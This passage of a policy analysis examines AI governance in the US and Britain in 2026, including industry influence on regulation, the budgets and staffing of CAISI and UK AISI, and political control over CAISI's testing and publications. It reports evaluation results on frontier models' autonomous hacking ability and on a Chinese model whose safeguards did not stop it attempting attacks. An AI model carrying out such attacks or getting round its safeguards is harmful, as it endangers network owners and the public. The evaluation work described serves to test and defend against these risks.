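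The number of times an agency cites a commenter is also a poor measure of influence. Love (2026), in *Hearing, not heeding*, analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and tracked changes to the binding text separately from changes to the accompanying explanation. Roughly two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no responsive change to the binding text. Agencies systematically cited comments they ended up rejecting, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record they can defend in court. Counting an agency's mentions of Larch would therefore tend to overstate Larch's success.

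Comments also arrive late, after officials have framed the problem. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, at which 21 people testified. The participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and alternative approaches to governing AI were sometimes described as infeasible or even anti-American. A company that has persuaded senators of this has less need to cite studies when it comments two years later.

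### Safety research as an argument against rules

Companies also influence what officials know by developing the tests and safeguards themselves. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that technology that companies present as protective can also help them resist regulation, by avoiding existing law or shaping future law.

One cited example of avoidance is Google's 2021 response to the EU's draft AI Act, which would have given regulators direct access to datasets. Google wanted the law to prioritize privacy-enhancing technologies, such as training a model across many users' devices without pooling their data, and said that using them would make such access difficult. This technique may well protect users, but it also leaves the regulator with less to inspect.

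Companies can use evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves, to shape future law. They describe these tests as rigorous enough to support their voluntary promises but too new to support strict legislation. In 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote of California's SB 1047 that the "nascency" of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." Yew and Judge describe a loop in which the science's immaturity justifies more research, governments and universities join in, and their participation makes the companies' voluntary promises look sufficient. They warn that government institutes could reassure the public instead of making AI safe, and note that UK AISI often doesn't disclose its results or whether companies acted on them. The AI Now Institute likewise saw the 2024 testing agreements as a sign that industry-centred expertise was leading the government.

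The companies' two claims are compatible up to a point, because a rough measurement can be good enough to justify a precaution but too unreliable to justify a fine. Researchers outside the companies also consider the science immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the specific test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

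Yew and Judge rely largely on what companies have said and funded, which shows how the argument from immaturity works but not that it has weakened any law. They don't claim that the techniques are ineffective, and they agree that regulators need technical expertise to check what industry tells them.

The best reply to such criticism is that safety research gives regulators tools they lack. A legislature can prohibit models that help people attack hospitals, but nobody can enforce the prohibition without a way to test whether a model provides that help. An agency can use a company-funded test, provided agency staff understand it well enough to find its weaknesses and change it. CAISI could not have done its 40 evaluations without a science of evaluation, though that science is still young.

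Immaturity is also a less convenient argument for companies than it first appears, because tests that can't reliably show that a model is dangerous can't reliably show that it is safe either. Immature tests weaken the case for a law that bans any model above a certain score, but not the case for requiring companies to report incidents, keep records or admit inspectors, since none of these duties needs a mature test. A company that objects only to fixed thresholds may be right, but one that cites immature science against all of these measures is using the argument much as Yew and Judge describe.

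### Company frameworks as templates for law

Evaluations matter most in companies' safety frameworks, which set out what a developer will do as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all contain if-then commitments, which are promises to adopt corresponding safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of capability. Anthropic based its levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories follow when handling dangerous organisms.

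California and New York now require large developers to publish frameworks that were previously voluntary, and the EU's code of practice contains a similar commitment. More company practices may become law. In September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that commits each company to internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the passage "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and the companies will meet to set standards themselves.

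There is a good case for basing safety laws on companies' own plans. Companies knew more than legislators about what a safety plan for a frontier model could contain, and a plan that a developer already follows is at least feasible. Larch can also abandon a voluntary promise when a rival gets ahead, but it would risk a penalty if the law required it to keep that promise.

Laws based on companies' safety frameworks can also reproduce the gaps in those frameworks. Suppose a company called Larch promises extra safeguards once its model can break into a hospital network without human help. A law requiring Larch to follow its framework would penalize it for breaking that promise, but not for choosing a condition that excludes a model needing ten minutes of help. Larch could also change its legal duty if the law let it revise the condition later.

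Whether copying company safety frameworks into law amounts to regulatory capture depends on which parts legislators copied. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described voluntary safety policies as a way to set the agenda, which is some evidence that companies acted deliberately. It is harder to show that company influence caused the copying, because the frameworks were among the few worked examples available and legislators might have copied them without any lobbying. The public loses nothing if every company has to publish a plan in a format that lets officials compare them, so borrowing that part looks sensible.

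Leaving each company to decide what counts as dangerous is suspect, because it suits the companies and gives officials little to enforce. A ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, which New York proposed and then dropped, would have gone further. An agency could safely start from a company's framework if it had the power to demand a stricter threshold and the expertise to know when one is needed. If it could only check whether the framework exists, it would have to accept the company's own definition of danger.

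## Budgets, staff and legal powers of the US and British testing bodies

A government can challenge a company's definition of danger only if its staff understand the models and can act on what they find. CAISI and UK AISI do similar work with very different resources.

| Part of capacity | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million a year from Congress, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years | £60 million planned for 2026/27, about $80 million |
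| Technical staff | No public headcount; perhaps 30 | More than 100 |
| Computing | No public figure | Priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion |
| Pay | Federal pay, subject to legal limits | Mostly £65,000–£145,000 |
| Power over developers | None | None |

### Why the British budget looks six or eight times as large

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The official explanation of the spending agreement, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provides "up to $10,000,000" for the centre out of $1.85 billion for its parent institute, NIST, or about half of 1%. The money also came late. The fiscal year began in October 2025, but *NIST Budget Update*, a late-March presentation by Gates and Szakal (2026), listed the institute's spending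 plan as still under review by the executive branch.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to government technology. It counts half of the loan towards this year, for a total of about $15 million. The same fund awarded the centre $10 million in July 2024, according to the General Services Administration (GSA, 2024). Representative Haley Stevens described that award to FedScoop as a one-time grant, and it is unclear whether this is the money Transformer calls a loan. Either way, the money runs out after two years, so the centre can't safely use it to hire permanent staff.

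In its published spending plans, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) gave UK AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, enough "to maintain current operations". At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, these amounts are about $89 million and $80 million. The gap between the British and American budgets depends on which British year one uses and whether one counts the American loan.

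| UK AISI's budget as a multiple of CAISI's | CAISI without the loan ($10m) | CAISI with half the loan ($15m) |
|---|---|---|
| £60 million (2026/27) | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| £66 million (2025/26) | 8.9 | 5.9 |

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which fits a British budget of £60 million and a US budget of $10 million. Transformer's "almost six times" fits £66 million and $15 million. Neither outlet shows its calculation, but both ratios closely match these figures. The loan explains most of the difference between the ratios, since counting it cuts the ratio by a third, while the choice of British year changes it by only a tenth. The best estimate is that the British body has about five and a half times as much as CAISI to spend now, and eight times as much that it can rely on from year to year.

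The funding gap will probably widen. In October 2026 the British government promised UK AISI an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which does not specify how many years the money covers. If it were spread evenly over the three financial years after this one, it would raise the annual budget to £100 million, more than 13 times what Congress gives CAISI. A House bill would double CAISI's budget to $20 million.

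Industry has asked for better-funded testers in both countries. ABC News reported that OpenAI urged American policymakers to give CAISI more money. In *Budget Bytes*, the trade body techUK welcomed the extra British funding, which it said it had requested. These requests are evidence against the idea that AI companies keep government testers underfunded, but the companies risk little by making them while the testers have no legal powers.

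### What $10 million buys

Suppose a specialist costs CAISI $300,000 a year, including salary, benefits, secure equipment, office space and a share of managers' and lawyers' time. Twenty-five specialists would cost $7.5 million, leaving $2.5 million for computing and everything else. Thirty-three would use almost the whole budget. The $300,000 is an assumption, and CAISI's actual spending may differ.

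Suppose also that five American developers each release four major models a year, and that five Chinese models need testing too. That makes 25 models, or one for each specialist, with $100,000 of computing for each. If each specialist works 46 weeks a year, each model gets 46 person-weeks, or five people for about nine weeks.

Testers can't spend all their time testing. They have to build new tests when the old ones become too easy for models, and ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI has seventeen assignments under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. If other work takes half their time, five people get about four and a half weeks with each model to cover hacking, biology and chemistry. Releases also cluster, and if three developers submit models in the same month, each model gets about 17 person-weeks.

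The amount left for computing depends heavily on the assumed cost per head. Hiring the same 25 people would leave $5 million for computing at $200,000 each, and nothing at $400,000. Half of the loan would triple the computing budget in the original example, or pay for 16 more specialists for a year. With the original example's cost per head and share set aside for computing, the British budget would pay for 200 specialists and leave $20 million for computing.

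The assumptions are close to the little that is publicly known. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. UK AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, so if the ratio also holds for technical jobs, CAISI has roughly 30. CAISI had done about 40 evaluations by May 2026. That is about two a month since it signed its first agreements with developers in August 2024, close to the 25 a year in the example, though the count doesn't show how thorough each evaluation was.

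Computing is likely to take a growing share of the testing bodies' budgets. A chemistry quiz costs little to run, but frontier models can now work independently for days, and testing one on a long cyberattack means paying for days of computing. Testers usually have to repeat the test several times because a model may fail once and succeed on the next attempt. A flat budget of $10 million therefore buys less testing each year. UK AISI is partly protected because it has priority access to computing in Britain's public research programmes.

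CAISI can save money by using tests that other organisations build. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, published a test called DualChem through a partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the test's purpose as helping government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. CAISI still needs chemists who can tell whether the test contains the right questions. Without them, the centre has only replaced its dependence on developers with dependence on one of their suppliers.

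### Why specialists are hard to recruit

Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a House committee that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. He wanted CAISI to attract talented people for "tours of duty", or temporary spells in government. These could suit someone who has already made money at a developer, but they make staffing less stable. Someone planning to return to industry in two years also has the same mixed incentives as any official who hopes for a later job there.

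Britain has dealt with pay more directly. According to *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, an AI Security Institute job advertisement with an August 2026 deadline, the institute pays a civil service salary plus a technical allowance, outside the government's usual pay framework for digital jobs. At the top level, the salary is £74,605 and the allowance £70,395, for a total of £145,000. The institute also contributes 28.97% of the salary, but not of the allowance, to a pension, which adds about £21,600. A technical specialist can therefore earn almost as much as the institute's director, whose job was advertised at £100,000–£162,500.

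The institute has hired impressively for a body of its age. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team. The allowance probably helped to attract them, but its effect can't be separated from that of the institute's early access to frontier models and close contact with the prime minister's office. The leaders' backgrounds also raise the concern about past employers that reportedly led to Collin Burns losing his job at CAISI, but Britain has evidently decided that their expertise outweighs it.

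The American centre, CAISI, has also attracted excellent people. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Transformer reports that many regard its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. In March 2026 CAISI invited AI experts to express interest in working there (Smith, 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). There appear to be no public figures on how many joined as a result. CAISI's difficulty seems to be hiring and keeping enough experts.

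Hiring rules further reduce the pool of candidates. Applicants for the British programme manager's job may be of any nationality, but they need a security clearance, which normally requires having lived in Britain for the past five years. This requirement is awkward because the best people in the profession move between countries, but a government can hardly drop it for staff who will handle unreleased models and secret information about weapons.

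Governments have traditionally made up for low pay with job security, but CAISI can't offer much of it. On the first day of Trump's second term, the federal personnel office suggested in a memo about general cost-cutting that agencies consider firing probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* notes that virtually all of the institute's staff were probationary because it was so new, so firing them would have nearly emptied it. The office later clarified that it was not ordering dismissals, and the institute survived.

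In February 2026 the personnel office finished a rule that would let the administration remove job protection from 50,000 career civil servants in roles that influence policy. Opponents are challenging it in court. The Korea Times' *AI has no future without credible regulation* (2026), an opinion column, warns that a technical employee who found a favoured company's model unsafe could be fired for saying so. It isn't clear whether model testers would count as influencing policy, but the uncertainty may lead candidates with an offer from a frontier developer to take it instead.

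Every departure is also a significant loss for a small staff. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. If the centre has about 30 specialists and all three officials were among them, it would lose about a tenth of its specialists.

### Do better-funded testers find more?

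Developers publish system cards, documents that describe how they tested a model and what they found. Transformer compared two from 2026, OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models. Both listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found, but none from CAISI.

This is what one would expect if money and staff matter, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a lack of credit could reflect secrecy as easily as a lack of findings. The companies write the cards and decide whom to credit. Some of CAISI's testing is done in classified settings, and a finding about weapons may be too sensitive to publish. The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, and the centre may have preferred to stay out of the companies' documents too.

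The two bodies may also look for different things. NIST describes CAISI's work with developers as testing for "priority national security capabilities". Such a test might measure whether a model can help design a weapon, while a list of weaknesses comes from trying to get round the model's safeguards. A body that ran only capability tests could therefore do them very well without ever being named in a list of vulnerabilities.

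The two bodies can also be compared by their published reports. The AI Security Institute found that recent open models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. This finding is useful to officials because a closed model's safeguards protect the public only until someone can download a model that does the same thing without them. The institute has also published an evaluation of an early version of Mythos. CAISI's published work includes an evaluation, listed on NIST's website, of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For the period since June, however, differences in the number of reports would mostly reflect the two governments' publication policies rather than their testers' skill.

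Even if UK AISI does find more than CAISI, its budget may not be the only reason, because it also has closer relations with the rest of its government and steadier political support. A fair comparison would give both bodies the same version of a model for the same number of weeks, and let someone with clearance in both countries compare the results. Without one, it is reasonable to think that CAISI's small staff limits what it finds, since it has only a few weeks per model, but the evidence does not show how much it misses.

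A testing body can also find a danger without having much influence on the government's response. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer concludes that those evaluations had little influence on the decision, which the president's advisers and several business leaders fought over. Eight times the budget would have given CAISI better evidence in that dispute without giving it more say in the outcome.

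### What neither body can do

If testers at CAISI or UK AISI discover that a company's model can break into hospital networks, they can tell the company and warn other officials. They can't demand its internal records to find out how long its staff have known, order it to postpone the release, fine it for releasing the model anyway, or make it submit its next model. The British government has promised legislation on frontier AI but delayed it.

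Other parts of government have some of these powers. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent department, imposed the export controls on Anthropic's models. But CAISI has to persuade other officials to use such powers, which may suit the problem poorly because export law exists to keep technology from foreigners, and a dangerous model can also harm people at home.

UK AISI seems better placed to persuade. Leung is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps defend British networks. But this influence depends heavily on individuals, and a new prime minister could choose another adviser. CAISI has a different handicap. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research, so the same few people have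 to keep companies willing to cooperate and also tell them when their models are dangerous.

Publishing results gives testers some leverage even without legal powers, because customers, investors and legislators can act on a bad result. American car-safety officials publish crash-test data, but they can also set standards. CAISI lost that leverage when its reports stopped. UK AISI still publishes, which puts its access to later models at some risk.

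Legal powers would help only if the budget grew with them. In the illustration, CAISI's 25 specialists have 1,150 person-weeks a year. If a law barred developers from releasing a major model until CAISI had examined it, and a proper examination took 100 person-weeks, the 25 models released each year would require 2,500 person-weeks. The backlog would grow by more than a year's work every year, and CAISI would soon have to choose between delaying safe models and approving models it had barely tested.

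## Leadership changes and political control at the US testing centre

CAISI's budget from Congress has stayed flat, while its leaders, name and instructions have kept changing. Such changes can substantially reduce an agency's capacity even without budget cuts.

### How instability weakens an agency

If five of CAISI's roughly 30 specialists left after a change of director, and each replacement took six months to hire and clear, the centre would lose 30 person-months of work. The replacements would then have to learn the tests, and their predecessors probably wouldn't have written down everything they knew about particular developers.

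Voluntary agreements can also stall when a director leaves. Suppose Larch has promised the director its next model in June, but he leaves in May. Larch's lawyers wait to find out whether his successor will honour the confidentiality terms, and the model goes on sale before anyone in government has tested it. Larch's security chief, who used to know whom to call about a dangerous finding, may call whichever office is most sympathetic if an acting director, a cabinet secretary and two White House offices all seem to be in charge.

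Caution among staff is harder to observe. A tester who has seen two directors leave within a few months may call an alarming result "preliminary" or propose another month of tests without anyone telling her to.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American power grids, hospitals and other vital systems from hackers, is an extreme case of unstable leadership. It has had no Senate-confirmed director since the Biden administration ended. The Trump administration cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. Cybersecurity Dive's *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort* reports that many of its longtime partners in critical infrastructure no longer trust it for guidance or help. Layoffs and service cuts did much of that damage, so the effect of unstable leadership alone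 can't be isolated in this case.

CAISI is in better shape. Two sources told Transformer in July 2026 that its testing and research were continuing as before. But it has had many disruptions for a body founded in 2024.

| Date | Event | Official reason |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | The Commerce Department renames the AI Safety Institute and revises its mission | To support innovation and end "censorship and regulations" |
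| May 2026 | A page about three testing agreements disappears from the department's website | None |
| June 2026 | Administration officials tell CAISI to stop publishing model assessments | None on the record |
| July 2026 | The White House launches Gold Eagle, a cybersecurity programme, without CAISI | None |
| July 2026 | Director Chris Fall leaves after three months | The post was always temporary |
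| Autumn 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI | None beyond the president's new term for AI |
| October–November 2026 | Reports describe staff answering to the White House | Coordination problems with the Commerce Department |

### The new name and mission in 2025

Under Biden, the AI Safety Institute signed the first testing agreements, drafted guidance to help developers assess and reduce risks, and tested a model jointly with its British counterpart. It also set up a task force on national security testing, with experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and other bodies.

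Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the change in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation in the guise of national security and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards," although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone.

The centre's work changed less than the language used to describe it. FedScoop judged that its primary role was more or less the same. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of the centre's core mission. The task force also survived and had grown by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

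Two parts of the mission deserve more suspicion. The department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, which could discourage work on dangers not yet demonstrated. It also told CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology, which makes CAISI an advocate for the American companies whose models it tests.

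Political control is the best explanation for that second task. The companies clearly benefit from it, but there is no sign that they asked for it. The department's own statement is good evidence that a new administration openly gave the agency different priorities.

### The missing web page

Fall took over in late April 2026, after the White House had reportedly pushed out Collin Burns. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had worked at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) gives his full career history. In early May, CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

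By 11 May the announcement was no longer on the Commerce Department's site. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the link first produced an error message and later led to CAISI's website. The reporters checked the site themselves, so the removal is well established, but the department never explained why it happened.

The removal came while officials were fighting over who should test models. One person told The Washington Post that the contest between the Commerce Department and national security aides was a "knife fight". The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, wanted a new evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that security officials argued that because Anthropic's Mythos could find and exploit software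 flaws by itself, intelligence agencies rather than a civilian standards body should evaluate such models. Lawfare said that using the spy agencies' expertise made sense, but that CAISI had a head start.

The record doesn't show whether the page's removal was an act of political control or an ordinary website change. Someone on the winning side of an argument that week may have wanted it gone, or a web editor may have been tidying up, which would fit the redirect. Nothing suggests that the agreements themselves lapsed or that the three companies wanted the announcement removed.

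### The halt to public assessments

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the executive order on reviewing frontier models. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, from unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order, though it could keep testing and sharing results inside the government. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's report, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction, which came amid concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

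Asked about this, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. She neither denied nor defended the instruction.

There are real security reasons to keep a report secret, even one that doesn't describe an attack in detail. Criminals can learn from it which model is worth stealing or tricking, and foreign governments can learn what American testers can detect. Officials who had just been surprised by Mythos could reasonably want a pause while they worked out what was safe to publish.

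But other testers had already published much of the information a pause might protect. UK AISI had released results for an early version of Mythos, summarised in AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. It was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. These results were available to anyone deciding whether to misuse Mythos.

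The halt was also only partial. On 23 July CAISI and its British counterpart released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In the same simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average. CAISI has also published an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, which came out a week after the Journal's report.

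CAISI still publishes, contrary to a widely repeated claim, but it seems to have stopped publicly assessing named American models. The Kimi K3 report gives results for leading American models without naming them.

Security concerns do not easily explain that pattern. Moonshot was about to let anyone download Kimi K3. The testers reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gave it access. If the main worry were telling criminals which model to use, publishing this report was riskier than publishing one on an American model behind its developer's safeguards. Defenders needed the warning, but they also need warnings about American models. A better security argument is that CAISI sees unreleased American models and companies' confidential information, and officials may have wanted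 new rules for handling both.

### The Budd and Khanna letters

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter on 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). Budd called the NSA's expertise critical for dealing with the security weaknesses of leading models, and wanted the agency to work with CAISI. He argued that published findings help other researchers and test developers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. He asked that CAISI be free to publish "to the extent possible", which would still allow some findings to be kept secret.

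Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August in a letter published by the Democratic members of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). In his most telling complaint, he cited reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models left out whether the models repeat party talking points. The administration's own AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study this and to publish the results as appropriate.

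The security case can't explain that omission, because learning that a chatbot won't discuss a massacre doesn't help a hacker. Lack of time might explain it for Kimi K3, since the testers published a week after the model's release and ran only a selection of hacking tests.

Khanna asked for answers by 1 September, including the specific justification for the halt. Neither letter appears to have received a public reply. When the Associated Press asked about CAISI in November, the White House did not answer its specific questions, ABC News reported.

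The letters show that members of both parties objected, which makes it harder to dismiss the criticism as partisan. They don't independently confirm what the Journal's unnamed sources said, because Budd relied on the Journal's article as evidence of the halt, and Khanna relied on that article and on Transformer.

### What CAISI could publish safely

Budd's phrase "to the extent possible" could be more exact. The danger depends on the kind of finding, so a single rule for whole reports is crude.

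| Finding | Danger in publishing it | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Which version CAISI tested, and for how long | Almost none | Publish |
| Propaganda and censorship | Almost none | Publish |
| Overall score on a hacking test | Tells attackers which model is most useful | Publish, as CAISI did for Kimi K3 |
| Whether safeguards held | Encourages attackers to look for the same gap | Publish the result once the developer has had time to respond |
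| A flaw in someone's software | Attackers may use it before the owner repairs it | Publish after the repair |
| Attack code or the wording that defeated a safeguard | Lets others repeat the attack | Withhold |
| Detailed results on biological or chemical weapons | May show which steps a model can help with | Share with cleared officials and publish a general conclusion |

In July Britain's AI Security Institute published hacking results for GLM-5.2 and another named Chinese model, without instructions for repeating the attacks. This suggests that a government can publish such results while leaving out the dangerous details. A cautious government could still delay an American report for a few weeks, but it would find it harder to justify withholding the whole report for months.

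Security caution probably contributed to the halt, at least at first. This is compatible with political control, which concerns who made the decision, since White House officials can overrule testers for good security reasons. They may also have had poor reasons. Cairncross's office had recently proposed a rival evaluation centre, and an office that wants another body's work may be quick to see risks in how that body does it. According to the Journal's sources, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

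Industry capture has less support as an explanation. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before the Journal's report, and according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, much of the industry wanted CAISI to be the government's main contact for AI companies. These statements don't rule out quiet lobbying for the halt, since a developer can want expert government testers and still prefer that their findings stay private, but no one has produced evidence of such lobbying. It isn't possible to say how much of the motive for the instruction was caution and how much was rivalry without its text or testimony from someone who helped write it.

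### Gold Eagle

The White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives reports of software flaws and coordinates their repair, on 14 July. Its announcement, *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), names the Treasury, the Pentagon and CISA among the bodies involved. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, citing CNBC, noted that CAISI was not among them.

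CAISI's absence from the clearinghouse is weak evidence of a snub or of anything else. The June order had already fixed the clearinghouse's membership without CAISI, as the law firm Steptoe explains, so nobody had to exclude it in July. Coordinating software repairs is also a different job from testing AI models, and closer to what CISA already did.

The order also gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA the more important job of building classified tests of models' hacking abilities. This division makes some sense because CAISI's mission covers unclassified evaluations, but CAISI already had agreements that allowed testing in classified settings. Either security caution or a desire for political control could explain the choice, and there is no evidence in the record that a company sought it.

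### Why Chris Fall left

Fall resigned on 20 July. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department confirmed the resignation without giving a reason and that a spokesperson for Trump declined to comment. An unnamed Commerce official then told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and that Arvind Raman, the new director of NIST, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks.

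Khanna wrote in the opening of his letter that Fall resigned, but in his questions to Lutnick he wrote that, according to public reporting, the White House "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. The Journal article he cited there appeared six weeks before Fall left, so it can't support the claim about Fall.

The resignation also followed a tense few weeks in which the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's new models and lifted them about two weeks later. According to Mitchell, Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". Nothing on the record supports the idea that Fall was punished for helping Anthropic or resigned in frustration. Johnson reported in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the White House had by then elevated CAISI's work, which doesn't suggest that it was trying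 to get rid of the centre.

The official account is plausible because Raman took office on 30 June, about when a search lasting several weeks would have started. The account explains why Fall would eventually leave, but not why he left before a replacement was ready. Neither the official's anonymous statement nor Khanna's accusation is strong evidence, and the cause of the departure remains unknown.

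The long vacancy in the director's post damages CAISI's capacity, whatever caused it. Raman became acting director while continuing to run NIST, and the department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks". He was still acting director in early November, nearly four months later. Running NIST limits the time he can give CAISI, and an acting director has less authority to promise developers how the centre will treat their secrets next year.

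### The second new name and the White House

Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. NIST retitled its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), to match, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre's mission on NIST's website is almost word for word the one from 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The change shows political control over the agency's wording, with no visible connection to industry or security. The practical harm is small, though foreign partners and job applicants have to keep track of a centre that has had three names in about a year and a half.

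In early October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. He named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it alongside officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. None of the leaders came from CAISI or the Commerce Department.

About a week later, The Information reported the plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to CNA, a senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. If so, Cairncross already had a part in running the centre when he helped to stop its reports. CNA also reports that a White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department made it necessary to bring CAISI's leaders closer to the White House. In September,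 the White House had told Axios that talk of a rivalry between Kratsios's office and the department was "fake news" (*Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, 2026).

In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to an unnamed White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff from reprisals. They may be disgruntled, but The Information had a similar account from a serving White House official who defended the change. The reported move is fairly credible because sources with opposite interests agree on its direction. It is less clear whether both reports describe the same arrangement.

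Supporters think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, since its evaluations of Anthropic's models seem to have had little influence on the administration's decision on export controls. But the move would also bring the staff into an internal dispute. In June, Cairncross was in conflict with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and his head of policy was planning to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

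Critics fear that officials could change or hide findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center objects more broadly that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and pushes aside privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. An elected president is entitled to set an agency's priorities, so closer supervision isn't improper in itself, but it endangers testing when the people who set policy can also change the results.

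The new reporting line looks most like political control, because the White House is taking direct charge of staff who formally answer to the Commerce Department. It isn't known whether this control serves industry, and nobody has reported the White House altering a test result. An informal arrangement would make such a change hard to detect, since there may be no written order for Congress to request. The developer might be the only outsider who knew the original result, and it would have little reason to complain if the change was in its favour.

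## How the White House settled its AI safety policy in 2026

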